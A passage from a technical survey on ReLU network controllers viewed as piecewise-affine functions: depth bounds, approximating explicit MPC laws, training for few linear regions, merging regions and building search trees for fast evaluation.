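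The first hidden layer computes the inner maxima and the second computes the outer one. Because the coefficients treat all inputs alike, only inputs sorted from largest to smallest need to be checked. For these, every inner maximum is one of its two inputs, and the overall maximum is x1. The coefficients must make all the bends cancel and the linear parts add up to x1, which gives a system of linear equations. Wang and Basu's system has 20 equations and 131 unknowns for five numbers, and 21,953 equations and 193,623 unknowns for eight. They could not solve the systems for nine and ten numbers in exact arithmetic with the computing time they had.

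In October 2026, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues proved in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* that two hidden layers suffice for every continuous PWA function with any number of inputs. Two is the minimum in general, because one hidden layer cannot represent max(0, x1, x2).

| Result | Sufficient hidden layers for d inputs | 4 states | 12 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues, 2018 | ⌈log2(d + 1)⌉ | 3 | 4 |
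| Bakaev and colleagues, 2025 | ⌈log3(d − 1)⌉ + 1, for d ≥ 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Rueß and colleagues, July 2026 | ⌈log6((d + 1)/2)⌉ + 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Brunck and colleagues, October 2026 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The proof by Brunck and colleagues translates functions into shapes. A linear function becomes a point, adding functions becomes adding shapes point by point, and taking a maximum becomes forming a convex hull. The maximum of n numbers becomes a simplex with n corners, which generalises the triangle and tetrahedron. Two hidden layers can produce any pyramid whose base is a parallelepiped. Brunck and colleagues write the simplex as a weighted combination of such pyramids plus lower-dimensional shapes, which they handle by induction.

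Reducing the depth can require an enormous increase in width. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) gives a formula for the widths of a simplified construction. For the maximum of five numbers, the construction has 16 neurons in the first hidden layer and 9,702 in the second, while a tournament needs 16 in total over three layers. For 13 numbers, which correspond to the 12 states of a quadrotor, the second layer has about 3 × 10^17 neurons, compared with 40 in a four-layer tournament. Smaller two-layer networks may exist, but these results do not yet provide a practical way to build a controller.

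Storing the weights is also a problem, because the proof by Brunck and colleagues divides by n! and a computer cannot store fractions such as 1/3 exactly in binary. The problem extends beyond this proof. An earlier theorem by Averkov, Hojny and Merkert shows that any network whose weights are all binary fractions needs at least three hidden layers to compute the maximum of ten or more numbers. The tournament avoids the problem because its weights are all 0, 1 or −1.

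### The network that training finds

Karg and Lucia's memory figures come from trained networks, not from the exact construction. Their main examples are a pendulum on a cart and two masses connected by springs. Both systems have four states and one input. For the masses, they trained a network on about 26,000 states, each paired with the input the exact law gives.

| | Masses | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
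| Horizon | 7 | 10 |
| Regions of the exact law | 2,317 | 1,638 |
| Memory for the exact law | 691.9 kB | 444.7 kB |
| Trained network | 6 layers of 6 neurons | 6 layers of 10 neurons |
| Memory for the network | 1.93 kB | 4.77 kB |
| Increase in average settling time | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| Safe starting states, relative to the exact law | 97.7% | 95.1% |

The last row compares how many of 10,000 simulated starting states led to trajectories that met all the constraints. The networks fit on a microcontroller with 32 kB of memory and perform almost as well as the control law they approximate, but they do not keep all of its guarantees.

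Depth helped in these experiments. Networks with a single hidden layer used slightly more memory than the deep ones, but their settling times were 12.5% and 6.0% longer than the exact law's.

An exact network might also not save any memory. At eight bytes per number, the trained network for the masses stores 247 numbers, while the exact law, stored as a list of regions, takes about 88,600. At least 85% of those describe region boundaries, since the 2,317 affine laws have five coefficients each, or fewer than 12,000 in total. An exact network of width five needs 240 bytes per hidden layer, so about 3,000 layers would take as much memory as the list. The network would be smaller only if γ and η had fewer than about 3,000 pieces in total, and Karg and Lucia do not report how many they have.

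Even Karg and Lucia's small demonstration of the exact theorem relies on training. The law has two states and five regions, and its γ and η have three pieces each, so the theorem calls for two networks, each with three layers of three neurons. Karg and Lucia fitted the weights to 1,000 random points and stopped when the largest error fell below 0.001. They regard this as exact, but it is an approximation by the definition used here.

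Training also places the region boundaries slightly away from those of the MPC law. A trained version of the saturated controller might bend at −2.03 and 1.98 instead of at −2 and 2, with slightly different slopes. Because the network then computes a different function from the MPC law, a verifier has to extract the regions from the network itself and can't reuse the law's critical regions.

Small errors matter most where the law lies exactly on a limit. The saturated controller returns −1 for every x above 2, so any output even slightly lower violates the limit. Li and You (2026), in *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control*, move the target control inputs slightly inside the limits before training to allow for such errors. If the targets lie between −0.95 and 0.95 and the network's error stays below 0.05, its output is always within the limits.

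Li and You also derive the first bounds on the width and depth sufficient to approximate an MPC law closely enough to guarantee closed-loop properties. The bounds do not depend explicitly on the number of critical regions, but they rise steeply with the number of states. In the approximation theorem they use, the error shrinks roughly as (width × depth)^(−2/d), where d is the number of states. To halve the error, width × depth must grow by a factor of about 4 with four states and about 64 with twelve. The bounds show only that a suitable network exists. Li and You do not resolve how to train one that meets the required error everywhere.

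## Can a controller be trained to have few regions?

An engineer who plans to list a controller's regions can design the controller to have few of them. The simplest way is to use very few neurons. The engineer can also train the network so that most neurons never switch, or fix the number of affine pieces before training. On several standard control tasks, controllers with at most 64 regions perform about as well as much larger ones, but on some harder tasks they do clearly worse.

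### Very small networks

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train two networks together: an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. Only the actor is used after training, so it can be small while the critic is as large as training requires. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (Orfanos and Lelis, 2023) uses this in a method called RES (ReLU Synthesizer), which trains a tiny actor alongside a critic with two layers of 256 neurons. RES then unfolds the actor into an oblique tree with one level per hidden neuron, so an actor with six hidden neurons gives a tree with at most 64 leaves.

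They tested RES on eight simulated tasks, most of which involve walking, running or swimming robots. They also trained actors with 32 neurons and counted the activation patterns that occurred over 100 episodes. They reported these counts as logarithms, which the last column of the table below converts to approximate counts. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Score with 6 neurons (at most 64 regions) | Score with 32 neurons | Patterns visited with 32 neurons |
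|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −4.8 | −3.7 | 510 |
| Walker2d | 4,797 | 5,238 | 340 |
| Hopper | 3,715 | 3,749 | 680 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,741 | 11,428 | 2,000 |
| Ant | 4,263 | 5,665 | 2,200 |
| Swimmer | 366 | 271 | 190 |
| BipedalWalker | 297 | 301 | 5,000 |
| Pendulum | −137 | −142 | 260 |

The small actors lost about a third of the return on HalfCheetah and a quarter on Ant. The difference was small on Hopper, BipedalWalker and Pendulum, and the small actor did better on Swimmer. The number of patterns a large network visits is a poor guide to how many the task needs. On BipedalWalker, the larger actor used about 5,000 patterns and scored only 1% more than an actor with at most 64.

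The 32-neuron scores come from trees that Orfanos and Lelis had pruned of every branch the network did not visit, so those trees are not exact conversions. The number of visited patterns is also only a lower bound on the larger network's region count.

The six-neuron trees scored higher than VIPER's distilled trees on all eight tasks. On five tasks they also beat π-PRL, a method that trains trees of the same depth directly. Orfanos and Lelis report six wins over π-PRL, but in their table π-PRL scores higher on Walker2d as well as on HalfCheetah and Ant. Training with π-PRL requires evaluating the whole tree, which takes time exponential in the tree's depth, while RES trains an ordinary network.

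Some tasks need even fewer regions. For a version of MountainCar with continuous acceleration, Orfanos and Lelis trained an actor with a single hidden neuron, which gives it two regions. It scored 92.8, above the 90 that counts as solving the task. In effect, it accelerates in whichever direction the car is already moving. The MountainCar controller that Chang and colleagues converted has 64 hidden neurons.

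The experiments by Cohan and colleagues also support starting with a small network. All 18 of their architectures, with 32 to 192 neurons, could reach scores near the best known on the locomotion tasks. The number of boundary crossings was roughly proportional to the number of neurons, so the smallest networks crossed about a sixth as many boundaries as the largest. HalfCheetah returns after a million training steps ranged from 2,576 to 5,036, but this range pools all sizes and training runs, so it does not show whether the smaller networks did worse.

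### Narrow first layers

A narrow first layer can reduce the count even when later layers are wide. Take a controller with 12 states, three neurons in its first hidden layer and 32 in its second. Serra and colleagues' bound gives at most

5,489 + 3·529 + 3·33 + 1 = 7,176

regions, compared with 462 million for a single layer of 32 neurons. The four terms correspond to zero, one, two or three first-layer neurons being off.

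In return, the controller can react to only three weighted sums of the 12 states. This may be acceptable when the controller has few outputs, because an affine law with three outputs also depends on only three such sums. The restriction is serious if the best gains vary a lot across the state space.

### Penalising neurons that switch

*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) calls a neuron stable if it stays on, or stays off, for every input in the domain. A stable neuron creates no boundary in that domain. Stability depends on the domain. In the four-region controller from the first section, both neurons stay on when x1 is between 2 and 3 and x2 is between −1 and 1, so the controller has a single law on that box.

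*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) points out that each neuron that becomes stable halves the worst-case number of cases for an exact verifier. The actual number of regions may fall by less.

Training for stability requires a lower bound L_j and an upper bound U_j on the weighted sum of each neuron j over the input box. Interval arithmetic provides both. The lower bound uses the smallest value of every input with a positive weight and the largest value of every input with a negative weight. The upper bound uses the opposite choices. Applying ReLU to both bounds gives the range of the neuron's output, which serves as an input range for the next layer.

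Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, adds the average of

min( max(−L, 0), max(U_j, 0) )

over all hidden neurons to the training loss. A stable neuron contributes zero. A neuron whose sum lies between −0.3 and 2 contributes 0.3, and training can remove this penalty by raising the lower bound to zero, so that the neuron is always on. A second penalty, on the average of U_j − L, narrows the ranges without aiming specifically at zero.

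*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) uses an older penalty, which adds −tanh(1 + L·U_j) for each neuron. The penalty is higher for unstable neurons because their L·U_j is negative. But tanh flattens for large negative values, so the penalty barely pushes a neuron towards stability if its range extends far on both sides of zero. Tsay's penalty keeps the same slope however far the nearer bound is from zero.

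Interval bounds can also penalise neurons that never switch. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and a second-layer neuron has the weighted sum ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1.5. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0.5 because it assumes both ReLUs can equal 1 at the same time. But the sum equals |x| − 1.5, which never exceeds −0.5, so the neuron is always off.

Tsay tested the penalties on surrogate models, networks that stand in for a complicated function inside an optimisation problem. The penalties reduced the time to solve the resulting MILPs by up to four orders of magnitude while keeping accuracy competitive. Solving time also depends on how tight the bounds are, so the number of regions may not have fallen by the same factor.

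Too much stability removes the nonlinearity a controller needs. If every neuron is stable, the controller is a single affine law. The two-neuron saturated MPC law must bend at x = −2 and x = 2, and a strong penalty over a larger interval would push training to remove those bends.

### Wider regions and sparser weights

Some penalties are meant to keep region boundaries away from the training data. Within one region, a neuron's weighted sum has the form a·x + b, and the distance from x to the hyperplane where the neuron would switch is |a·x + b| / ‖a‖. Penalizing small distances at the training points therefore widens the regions around them. For a controller, the training points would be states along its trajectories. The boundaries may move to states that the data do not cover, so typical runs could cross fewer boundaries without reducing the number of regions a verifier must check.

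Sparsity penalties push weights towards zero. Tsay cites work by Plate and colleagues in which stronger penalties on the size of the weights led to fewer linear regions. The effect is indirect, because multiplying all weights and biases in the first layer by the same positive number does not move its boundaries. Smaller weights reduce the number of regions only if they move the boundaries or disconnect neurons. A neuron with no remaining input weights never switches, and one with no remaining output weights does not affect the controller, so an engineer can remove both.

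Orfanos and Lelis use an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, mainly to shorten the tests in the tree. The penalty works well with one hidden layer, where each test uses the first layer's weights directly. In deeper layers, a test combines weights from several layers, so it may involve every input even if many weights are zero.

Researchers developed most of these penalties for image classifiers, where the aim is to prove that small changes to an image do not change its label. There is little published evidence, even from 2025 and 2026, on how the penalties affect controllers. A useful experiment would measure the return, the complete region count and the verification time for the same controller trained with and without each penalty.

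### Fixing the pieces before training

*Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2023) sets the number of pieces in advance. Its tool, LinCon, divides the state space into a grid of boxes and learns one affine law for each box.

An extra layer at the start of the network replaces each state by the lower and upper edges of its box. An ordinary network then reads these edges and returns the coefficients of the law, b and c1, …, cn. The controller's output is

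u = b + c1·x1 + … + cn·xn.

All states in one box produce the same edges and therefore the same coefficients. The inner network can be large and even use tanh without adding pieces. To extract the laws, LinCon evaluates the network once per box, which took less than 0.05 seconds in the experiments.

The laws can give different values where boxes meet. In an example with two states and four boxes, the laws give −0.17, −0.20, −0.28 and −0.30 at the origin, where all four boxes touch. To check whether such jumps do harm, Tian and colleagues added random noise to the states the controller received. Its reward declined at a rate similar to that of ordinary networks.

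They started each task with one box and refined the grid until the controller reached a preset reward. They did the same for controllers that apply a constant action in each box:

| Task | States | Boxes with affine laws | Boxes with constant actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B2 | 2 | 4 | 100 |
| CartPole | 4 | 16 | 254 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 1 | 412 |

B1 and B2 are small nonlinear benchmarks. The affine controllers' reward curves, averaged over five trials, were comparable to those of ordinary networks on all eight tasks in the study. Training took 6% to 30% longer on the four tasks in the table.

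The controller for the quadrotor, the 12-dimensional case, has only one box. A single affine law was enough to make the vehicle climb to the required height. This does not show that grids work well in 12 dimensions, where splitting every state's range in two would already create 4,096 boxes.

Tian and colleagues then verified the controllers with Flow*, a program that encloses all states a system can reach. They compared LinCon with Polar and Verisig 2.0, two tools that approximate an ordinary network with polynomials. LinCon handled all 26 test cases, Polar handled 20, and Verisig 2.0 handled 9, partly because it does not support ReLU. For the quadrotor, LinCon covered 15 control steps in 1,054 seconds, while the other tools completed only two steps in two hours.

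LinCon's largest speed-up over Verisig, 438.6 times, was on B5, a task with three states. Verisig took 1,443 seconds on one processor core to verify a tanh network with four layers of 200 neurons, and LinCon took 3.29 seconds. Polar took 157 seconds for the same network, so LinCon was 47.7 times faster. On some of the smaller ReLU networks, LinCon was only 1.4 times faster than Polar.

In these comparisons, LinCon verifies a controller designed to be verified, while the other tools verify ordinary networks. The results therefore show how much time an engineer can save by choosing the controller's form early, but not that LinCon would verify an existing network any faster.

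### Small networks that keep an MPC law's guarantees

For a controller that imitates MPC, a high average reward is not enough, because the original law often comes with a proof of stability. Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, look for small networks that keep this property. They write the network's output as the MPC input plus an error e(x), so that the closed loop becomes

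x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u_MPC(x(k)) + B e(x(k)).

The MPC law can tolerate a limited disturbance. If the largest error is below a threshold, every trajectory from a stated set satisfies the state constraints and converges to a small neighbourhood of the origin. The proof of convergence to the origin itself also bounds how fast the error can change from one state to another near the origin. If the network returns zero at the origin, this bound makes the error shrink as the state approaches the origin.

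Two MILPs compute these quantities exactly. They encode both the network's neurons and the optimality conditions of the MPC problem, so there is no need to list the critical regions. If the largest error exceeds the threshold, the solver also returns the state where it occurs. An engineer can add that state to the training data, enlarge the network if necessary, and retrain it.

Fabiani and Goulart tested this on chains of two to four masses connected by springs and dampers, with four to eight states. The neuron counts below include the outputs.

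| Case | Regions of the explicit law | Neurons | Largest error (limit) | Rate of change of error (limit) | Time for both MILPs (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2,235 | 41 | 0.002 (1.52) | 0.17 (0.19) | 22 |
| b | 9,161 | 42 | 0.007 (1.78) | 0.02 (0.21) | 225 |
| c | unfinished after 1 hour | 73 | 0.283 (1) | 1.49 (0.14) | 1,457 |
| d | unfinished after 1 hour | 62 | 0.009 (0.72) | 0.04 (0.12) | 868 |
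| e | unfinished after 1 hour | 62 | 0.007 (0.71) | 0.001 (0.12) | 1,119 |
| f | unfinished after 1 hour | 63 | 0.031 (0.47) | 0.8 (0.1) | 3,497 |

All six networks passed the first test, and four passed the second. The average increase in control cost was at most about 0.01%, even for the two networks that failed the second test. Those two may well be stable, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

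Fabiani and Goulart call these networks "minimum complexity", but they measure complexity in neurons and layers, not regions. The first network has 40 hidden neurons and four inputs, so the estimate N^d / d! gives about 107,000 regions, far more than the 2,235 of the control law it imitates. The network's true number of regions on a bounded domain may be much lower. The procedure also does not prove that a smaller network would fail.

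Li and You propose letting the permitted error grow with the distance from the origin, where the control input can be less precise without preventing convergence. When the target set around the origin is small, this greatly reduces their upper bound on the necessary network size. Their method rescales the network's input and output based on the state, so the complete controller is PWA only if the rescaling preserves that form.

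A follow-up paper, *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2022), bases the network's size on the number of regions in the control law it should imitate. The plants are linear, but their matrices can vary within known limits. For plants with two states, the network has two hidden layers of n neurons each, where n is the smallest number for which S(n, 2)² is at least the number of regions. This rule gave two to four neurons per layer for laws with 12 to 66 regions.

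This rule can give a network that is too small to copy a law exactly. It assigns two layers of two neurons to laws with 12 and 14 regions, because S(2, 2)² = 16. But Serra and colleagues' bound limits such a network to at most 11 regions, so it can match these laws exactly only if some of their regions share a formula.

The trained networks still passed the error test in all ten examples. For the law with 14 regions, the largest error was 0.0007, against a limit of 0.71. The proof guarantees that the state ends up in a copy of the starting set shrunk to between 1% and 9% of its original width, depending on the example, but not that the state converges to the origin.

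## How much can the partition be simplified without changing the controller?

An engineer can often shorten a list of regions without changing the controller's output for any state. For explicit MPC laws, published reductions reach about a factor of ten. Networks with continuous outputs usually have fewer regions that can be merged, unless something clips the output. An engineer can merge more regions when the controller chooses among a few actions, because only the chosen action has to stay the same.

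### When two regions can merge

Two regions can become one entry in the list if they have the same affine law and their union is convex. Convexity matters because most tools store a region as a set of linear inequalities that must all hold, and such a set is always convex. Take the controller

u = min(1, ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2)).

A network with two neurons in its first hidden layer and one in its second computes it as u = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2)). It has seven activation regions:

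| Region | Law |
|---|---|
| x1 > 0, x2 > 0, x1 + x2 < 1 | u = x1 + x2 |
| 0 < x1 < 1, x2 ≤ 0 | u = x1 |
| x1 ≤ 0, 0 < x2 < 1 | u = x2 |
| x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ 0 | u = 0 |
| x1 > 0, x2 > 0, x1 + x2 ≥ 1 | u = 1 |
| x1 ≥ 1, x2 ≤ 0 | u = 1 |
| x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≥ 1 | u = 1 |

The last three regions use the same control law, but no two of them have a convex union. For example, the output is 1 at (1, −1) and at (0.2, 0.8), but 0.6 at their midpoint, (0.6, −0.1). Redrawing the three regions cannot reduce their number, because the states with u < 1 form a convex set with three sides, and a convex region outside that set can run along only one of them. A list of convex regions therefore needs all seven entries.

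Merging does work for the four-region controller from the first section if we limit its output to at most 1. The limit splits two of the regions, which gives six, and two of the six have the law u = 1. Together these two form the convex set where x2 ≥ 1/2 and x1 + x2 ≥ 1, so we can merge them, which leaves five regions.

### Why neighbouring regions in a network rarely share a law

Suppose one neuron changes state between two neighbouring regions. Let a·x + b be its weighted sum, and let v be the change in the controller's output per unit of the neuron's output, given which later neurons are on. Switching the neuron on adds v·(a·x + b) to the law, so the two regions have the same law only if v = 0.

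In a network with one hidden layer, v consists of the neuron's outgoing weights, which are almost never all zero after training. In a deeper, fully connected network with typical weights, v is zero only where a whole later layer is off, the case Hanin and Rolnick describe. This happens in the seven-region example, where the second-layer neuron is off wherever u = 1, but it is unlikely when the layers are wide.

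The worked example by García Soto and Prabhakar fits this pattern. Their controller's five sectors have five different laws, so no two of them can be merged.

The effects of several neurons can also cancel exactly. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, use the identity

ReLU(2x) = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(1 − 2x) + ReLU(−2x) + 1.

Two of the three neurons on the right switch at x = 1/2, although the function does not bend there. Replacing the single neuron with these three adds a region boundary without changing the function. Small changes to the weights would generally make the function bend at this boundary, so training is unlikely to produce such a cancellation by chance.

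Zhang and Bölcskei also prove that a fixed set of rewriting rules connects any two ReLU networks that compute the same function on the unit cube, provided both satisfy a mild condition. In principle, an engineer could use these rules to simplify a network before listing its regions. But the theorem does not provide an efficient way to find the simplest network.

Equal laws are much more common in explicit MPC. Critical regions may differ only in later planned inputs, and the input limits produce the same constant law in many regions. A network trained to imitate such a law may only approximate the constant, with a slightly different law in each region, so those regions can no longer be merged. Clipping the network's output at the input limits makes the laws equal again.

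A program can often detect v = 0 from the activation pattern alone, by checking whether any path of active neurons leads to the output. Comparing computed coefficients is less reliable because of rounding, which a later section covers.

### Finding the shortest list

In *Optimal Complexity Reduction of Piecewise Affine Models based on Hyperplane Arrangements*, Geyer, Torrisi and Morari (2004) extend every facet of the partition to a full hyperplane. The hyperplanes cut the space into cells, and each cell has a marking, a list of signs that records which side of each hyperplane the cell lies on. The union of two cells is convex exactly when their markings differ in one sign. Once the markings are known, the algorithm can test for convexity without solving any linear programs.

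Activation patterns cannot replace these markings in a deep network. In the seven-region example, the fifth and sixth regions differ only in the state of the second neuron, yet their union is not convex because the third neuron's boundary bends where they meet. Patterns work as markings for the last hidden layer inside a single region of the earlier layers. But the regions inside it differ only in last-layer neurons, whose outgoing weights are rarely zero, so they can rarely be merged.

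Merging across the bends requires extending the facets, which can create many more cells than there were regions. The seven regions become 12 cells. If the boundaries of a two-input network lie on 1,000 different lines, there can be up to 500,501 cells.

The search then handles one law at a time:

1. Colour the cells with this law white and all others black.
2. Find the envelope, the region described by the signs that all white cells have in common.
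3. If the envelope contains no black cells, it becomes one merged region.
4. Otherwise, cut it along one of the hyperplanes and repeat the procedure on both parts.

The algorithm tries every hyperplane as the next cut and abandons a branch once that branch cannot beat the best division found so far. In an example with four lines, one cut is enough to merge four white cells into two regions.

Geyer and colleagues tested the method on an explicit control law with two states, 252 regions and 19 different affine laws. Extending the facets of the regions gave 135 hyperplanes and 5,200 cells. The method merged these cells into 39 regions, 84% fewer than in the original law. The whole calculation took 4.5 minutes on a desktop computer of the time. They recommend the method only for laws with few states and a limited number of regions.

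They also state that the result is the minimum number of non-overlapping regions that can be formed by joining cells. This is not always true, because the search is limited to cuts that span the envelope. For example, four long white bars arranged like a pinwheel around a black square form four regions, but every available cut splits one of the bars, so the search returns five.

A follow-up paper, *Optimal complexity reduction of polyhedral piecewise affine systems* (2008), describes the merging problem as NP-hard and adds a method that allows merged regions to overlap. This is harmless because overlapping regions have the same law. The method treats each sign in a marking as a yes-or-no variable. A merged region fixes some signs and leaves the others free, like one term in a logical formula. Finding the shortest list of regions then means finding the shortest formula that is true for all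 white cells and false for all black ones, a problem circuit designers have studied for decades. The paper reports reductions of up to a factor of ten.

Greedy merging is a simpler method that repeatedly joins two regions with the same law and a convex union until no such pair is left. The result depends on the order of the merges. Suppose four equal squares with the same law form an S, with two in the upper row and two in the lower row, shifted one square to the side. Joining each row gives two regions, but joining the two squares in the middle column first leaves three.

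### Leaving out saturated regions

If the output is at one of its limits in many regions, clipping is one way to leave those regions out of the list. It extends the unsaturated laws into the saturated regions and then limits the result. For the seven-region controller, clipping keeps the laws x1 + x2, x1, x2 and 0 on the four first-layer regions and applies min(1, ·) to the result, which reduces the list from seven entries to four.

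*Separating Functions for Complexity Reduction of Explicit Model Predictive Control* (Rauová, Kvasnica and Fikar, 2011) reports that clipping leaves, on average, about 1.3 times as many regions as there are unsaturated ones. The paper's method keeps only the unsaturated regions and adds a function p(x) that is positive wherever the output is at its maximum and negative wherever it is at its minimum. If a state lies in none of the stored regions, the sign of p gives the output. A suitable p always exists for a continuous control law, because regions at opposite limits cannot touch.

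To find a polynomial p, the algorithm solves an LP that gives p the right sign at the corners of all saturated regions. It then checks the rest of each region, adds any points where the sign is wrong and solves the LP again. This process is not guaranteed to end, but it never took more than ten rounds in over 500 random problems, and 90% of them needed only one.

One control law with two states had 225 regions. Its output was at the upper limit in 98 of them, at the lower limit in another 98, and unsaturated in the remaining 29. Storing only the 29 unsaturated regions and a cubic polynomial reduced the memory from 27 kB to 3.5 kB. In seven further examples of different sizes, 77% to 93% of the regions were saturated.

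A curved boundary is inconvenient for a verifier that works with polyhedra. Rauová and colleagues also build p as a small decision tree with linear tests, which avoids this problem. For the law with 225 regions, the tree had four nodes and took up 48 bytes.

These savings carry over to networks only if the controller clips its output. An engineer can then list the network's regions before clipping and apply the limits as a separate step. Regions where the unclipped output is always beyond the same limit can share one law and merge, even if the unclipped network has a different law in each.

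### Storing laws without convex regions

A lattice form, which writes the controller as minima and maxima of its affine laws, stores no region boundaries at all. The seven-region controller becomes

u = min(1, max(0, x1, x2, x1 + x2)).

This form can save memory even if no two regions have the same law, because the boundaries usually take up most of the storage. However, the formula may repeat a law in many groups. In *Minimal conjunctive normal expression of continuous piecewise affine functions*, Xu, van den Boom and colleagues look for the shortest such formula with methods adapted from Boolean logic. They first find all the groups of laws that could appear in a shortest formula, then choose among them by solving an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables.

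Another option is to allow non-convex regions. Oravec, Blažek and colleagues (2013), in *Polygonic Representation of Explicit Model Predictive Control*, store each region as a polygon described by its boundary. This saves memory, but finding the polygon that contains a given state takes more computation. To reduce that computation, they use convex approximations inside and outside each polygon, so that only states between the two approximations need to be tested against the polygon itself.

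### Merging by action

If a controller selects from a few actions, two leaves with the same action can merge when their union is convex, even if their scores follow different laws. The two action-1 leaves in the earlier three-leaf tree can merge this way, although the algorithm by Chang and colleagues keeps them separate.

The merging algorithms work the same way, with actions in place of laws. How much the list shrinks depends on the boundaries between actions. Chang and colleagues plotted these boundaries for several MountainCar controllers and found that the regions with a constant action became more complex as the networks got deeper. With a linear plant, merging by action is also safe for closed-loop proofs, because all states with the same action have the same dynamics.

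Some controllers allow several actions in a state, all of which satisfy the specification. *dtControl* (2020) describes a tool that turns formally verified controllers into decision trees and can choose among the permitted actions to keep the tree small. In five of the eight case studies with such a choice, the tree needed fewer than ten decision nodes. The resulting controller differs from the original but keeps the correctness guarantee. A ReLU network gives only one action in each state, so an engineer would have to prove which other actions are acceptable before simplifying its tree this way.

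### Sharing subtrees

The decision structures of Schlüter and colleagues turn a tree into a directed graph by sharing repeated leaves and subtrees. A tree for the seven-region controller has six tests and seven leaves. The three leaves with u = 1 can be merged into one, reducing the total to five leaves, even though the union of their regions is not convex.

Larger subtrees are harder to share because their tests must match as well as their laws. The tests come from real-valued weights and differ from branch to branch, and Schlüter and colleagues put the probability that two of them coincide at practically zero. A classifier's final answers are easier to share. Schlüter's group trained a network to compute a continuous version of exclusive-or, then assigned outputs of at least 0.5 to one class and the rest to the other. The resulting graph needed only two final nodes, one for each class.

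This saves memory but does not reduce the number of regions. Each path through the graph still describes its own polyhedron, so a verifier that checks one path at a time has as many cases as before.

### Accepting a small error

Holaza et al. (2014) distinguish methods that preserve the control law, such as merging, clipping and lattice forms, from methods that accept some loss of performance for a simpler law. *Controller Complexity Reduction for Piecewise Affine Systems Through Safe Region Elimination* (Christophersen, Zeilinger and colleagues, 2007) takes the second approach, removing regions from an optimal control law while preserving stability and feasibility and limiting the loss of performance. The 2008 paper on optimal merging also includes a variant with an adjustable error.

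The simplest way to approximate a network is to remove a neuron that has little effect. In a network with one hidden layer and one output, removing a neuron with outgoing weight v changes the output by at most |v| times the neuron's largest output over the domain. If v is 0.001 and the neuron's output never exceeds 5, the error is at most 0.005. The engineer can then verify and deploy the smaller network, or deploy the original and treat the error as a disturbance in the proof.

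## Which form runs fastest: the network, its unfolded tree or a search tree?

At every control step, the processor has to compute a control input from the current state before the next step begins. With the network, this takes one forward pass. With a list of regions, the processor has to find the region that contains the state, which is called point location, and then apply that region's control law. A search tree built over the finished list usually needs the fewest operations, while the network usually needs the least memory.

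### One controller in four forms

Suppose a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons and one output has 1,000 regions in the domain where the controller operates.

A forward pass takes 2·32 + 32·32 + 32·1 = 1,120 multiplications and as many additions. The processor has to store 1,120 weights and 65 biases.

A linear scan checks each region's inequalities in turn until it finds a region where all of them hold. By Gaines and Bi's result, regions with two inputs have at most about four sides on average, so the list contains about 4,000 inequalities with two multiplications each. A scan that reaches the end of the list can take 8,000 multiplications, seven times as many as the network. It usually takes fewer because it can reject a region at the first inequality that fails, but a controller with a deadline must meet it even in the worst case. By this count, the scan is sure to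 take fewer multiplications than the network only if there are fewer than about 140 regions.

The unfolded tree tests one neuron after another, so a path has at most 64 tests, each requiring two multiplications, and many paths are shorter.

A search tree uses the same kind of test but can put the most informative tests first. If each test halves the number of remaining regions, ten tests are enough to find the right one among 1,024 (2^10).

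| Form | Multiplications, worst case | Numbers stored | Memory at 4 bytes per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 1,120 | 1,185 | 4.7 kB |
| Linear scan | about 8,000 | about 15,000 | 60 kB |
| Unfolded tree | 130 | about 6,000 | 24 kB |
| Balanced search tree | 22 | about 6,000 | 24 kB |

The figures for the trees include two multiplications to evaluate the affine law in the leaf. Both trees have 999 tests and 1,000 leaves. Each test and leaf stores three numbers, and each test also needs pointers to its two children. Real search trees are rarely this well balanced and often have extra leaves.

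The differences are larger for ACAS Xu. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, six layers of 50 neurons and five outputs, so a forward pass takes 13,000 multiplications. A balanced search tree over the 39,835 regions reported earlier would take 105, but the tree's tests and laws would take up about 5.7 MB, compared with 53 kB for the network.

*Efficient evaluation of mp-MIQP solutions using lifting* (2013) notes that the work per test grows linearly with the number of inputs. The number of tests grows only logarithmically with the number of regions. A controller with more inputs may therefore still have a fast search tree, but the tree may not fit in memory.

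### How to build a search tree

Tøndel, Johansen and Bemporad (2002), in *Evaluation of Piecewise Affine Control via Binary Search Tree*, start from the finished list of regions and extend every region boundary to a full hyperplane. These hyperplanes are the candidate tests. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. For every hyperplane, determine which regions lie on each side and which it cuts.
2. At the current node, count how many different laws would remain on each side of each hyperplane.
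3. Choose the hyperplane for which the larger of the two counts is smallest. If several are equally good, prefer one that leaves fewer regions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on both branches, and stop a branch when only one law remains.

Most networks have about as many distinct affine laws as regions. In explicit MPC, many regions share a law, so the search tree can stop much earlier, even if nobody has merged those regions beforehand.

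The seven-region controller from the previous section, u = min(1, ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2)), has five different laws and five candidate lines:

| First test | Laws left on the two sides | Regions cut |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | 3 and 3 | none |
| x2 = 0 | 3 and 3 | none |
| x1 + x2 = 1 | 1 and 5 | 2 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 and 5 | 1 |
| x2 = 1 | 1 and 5 | 1 |

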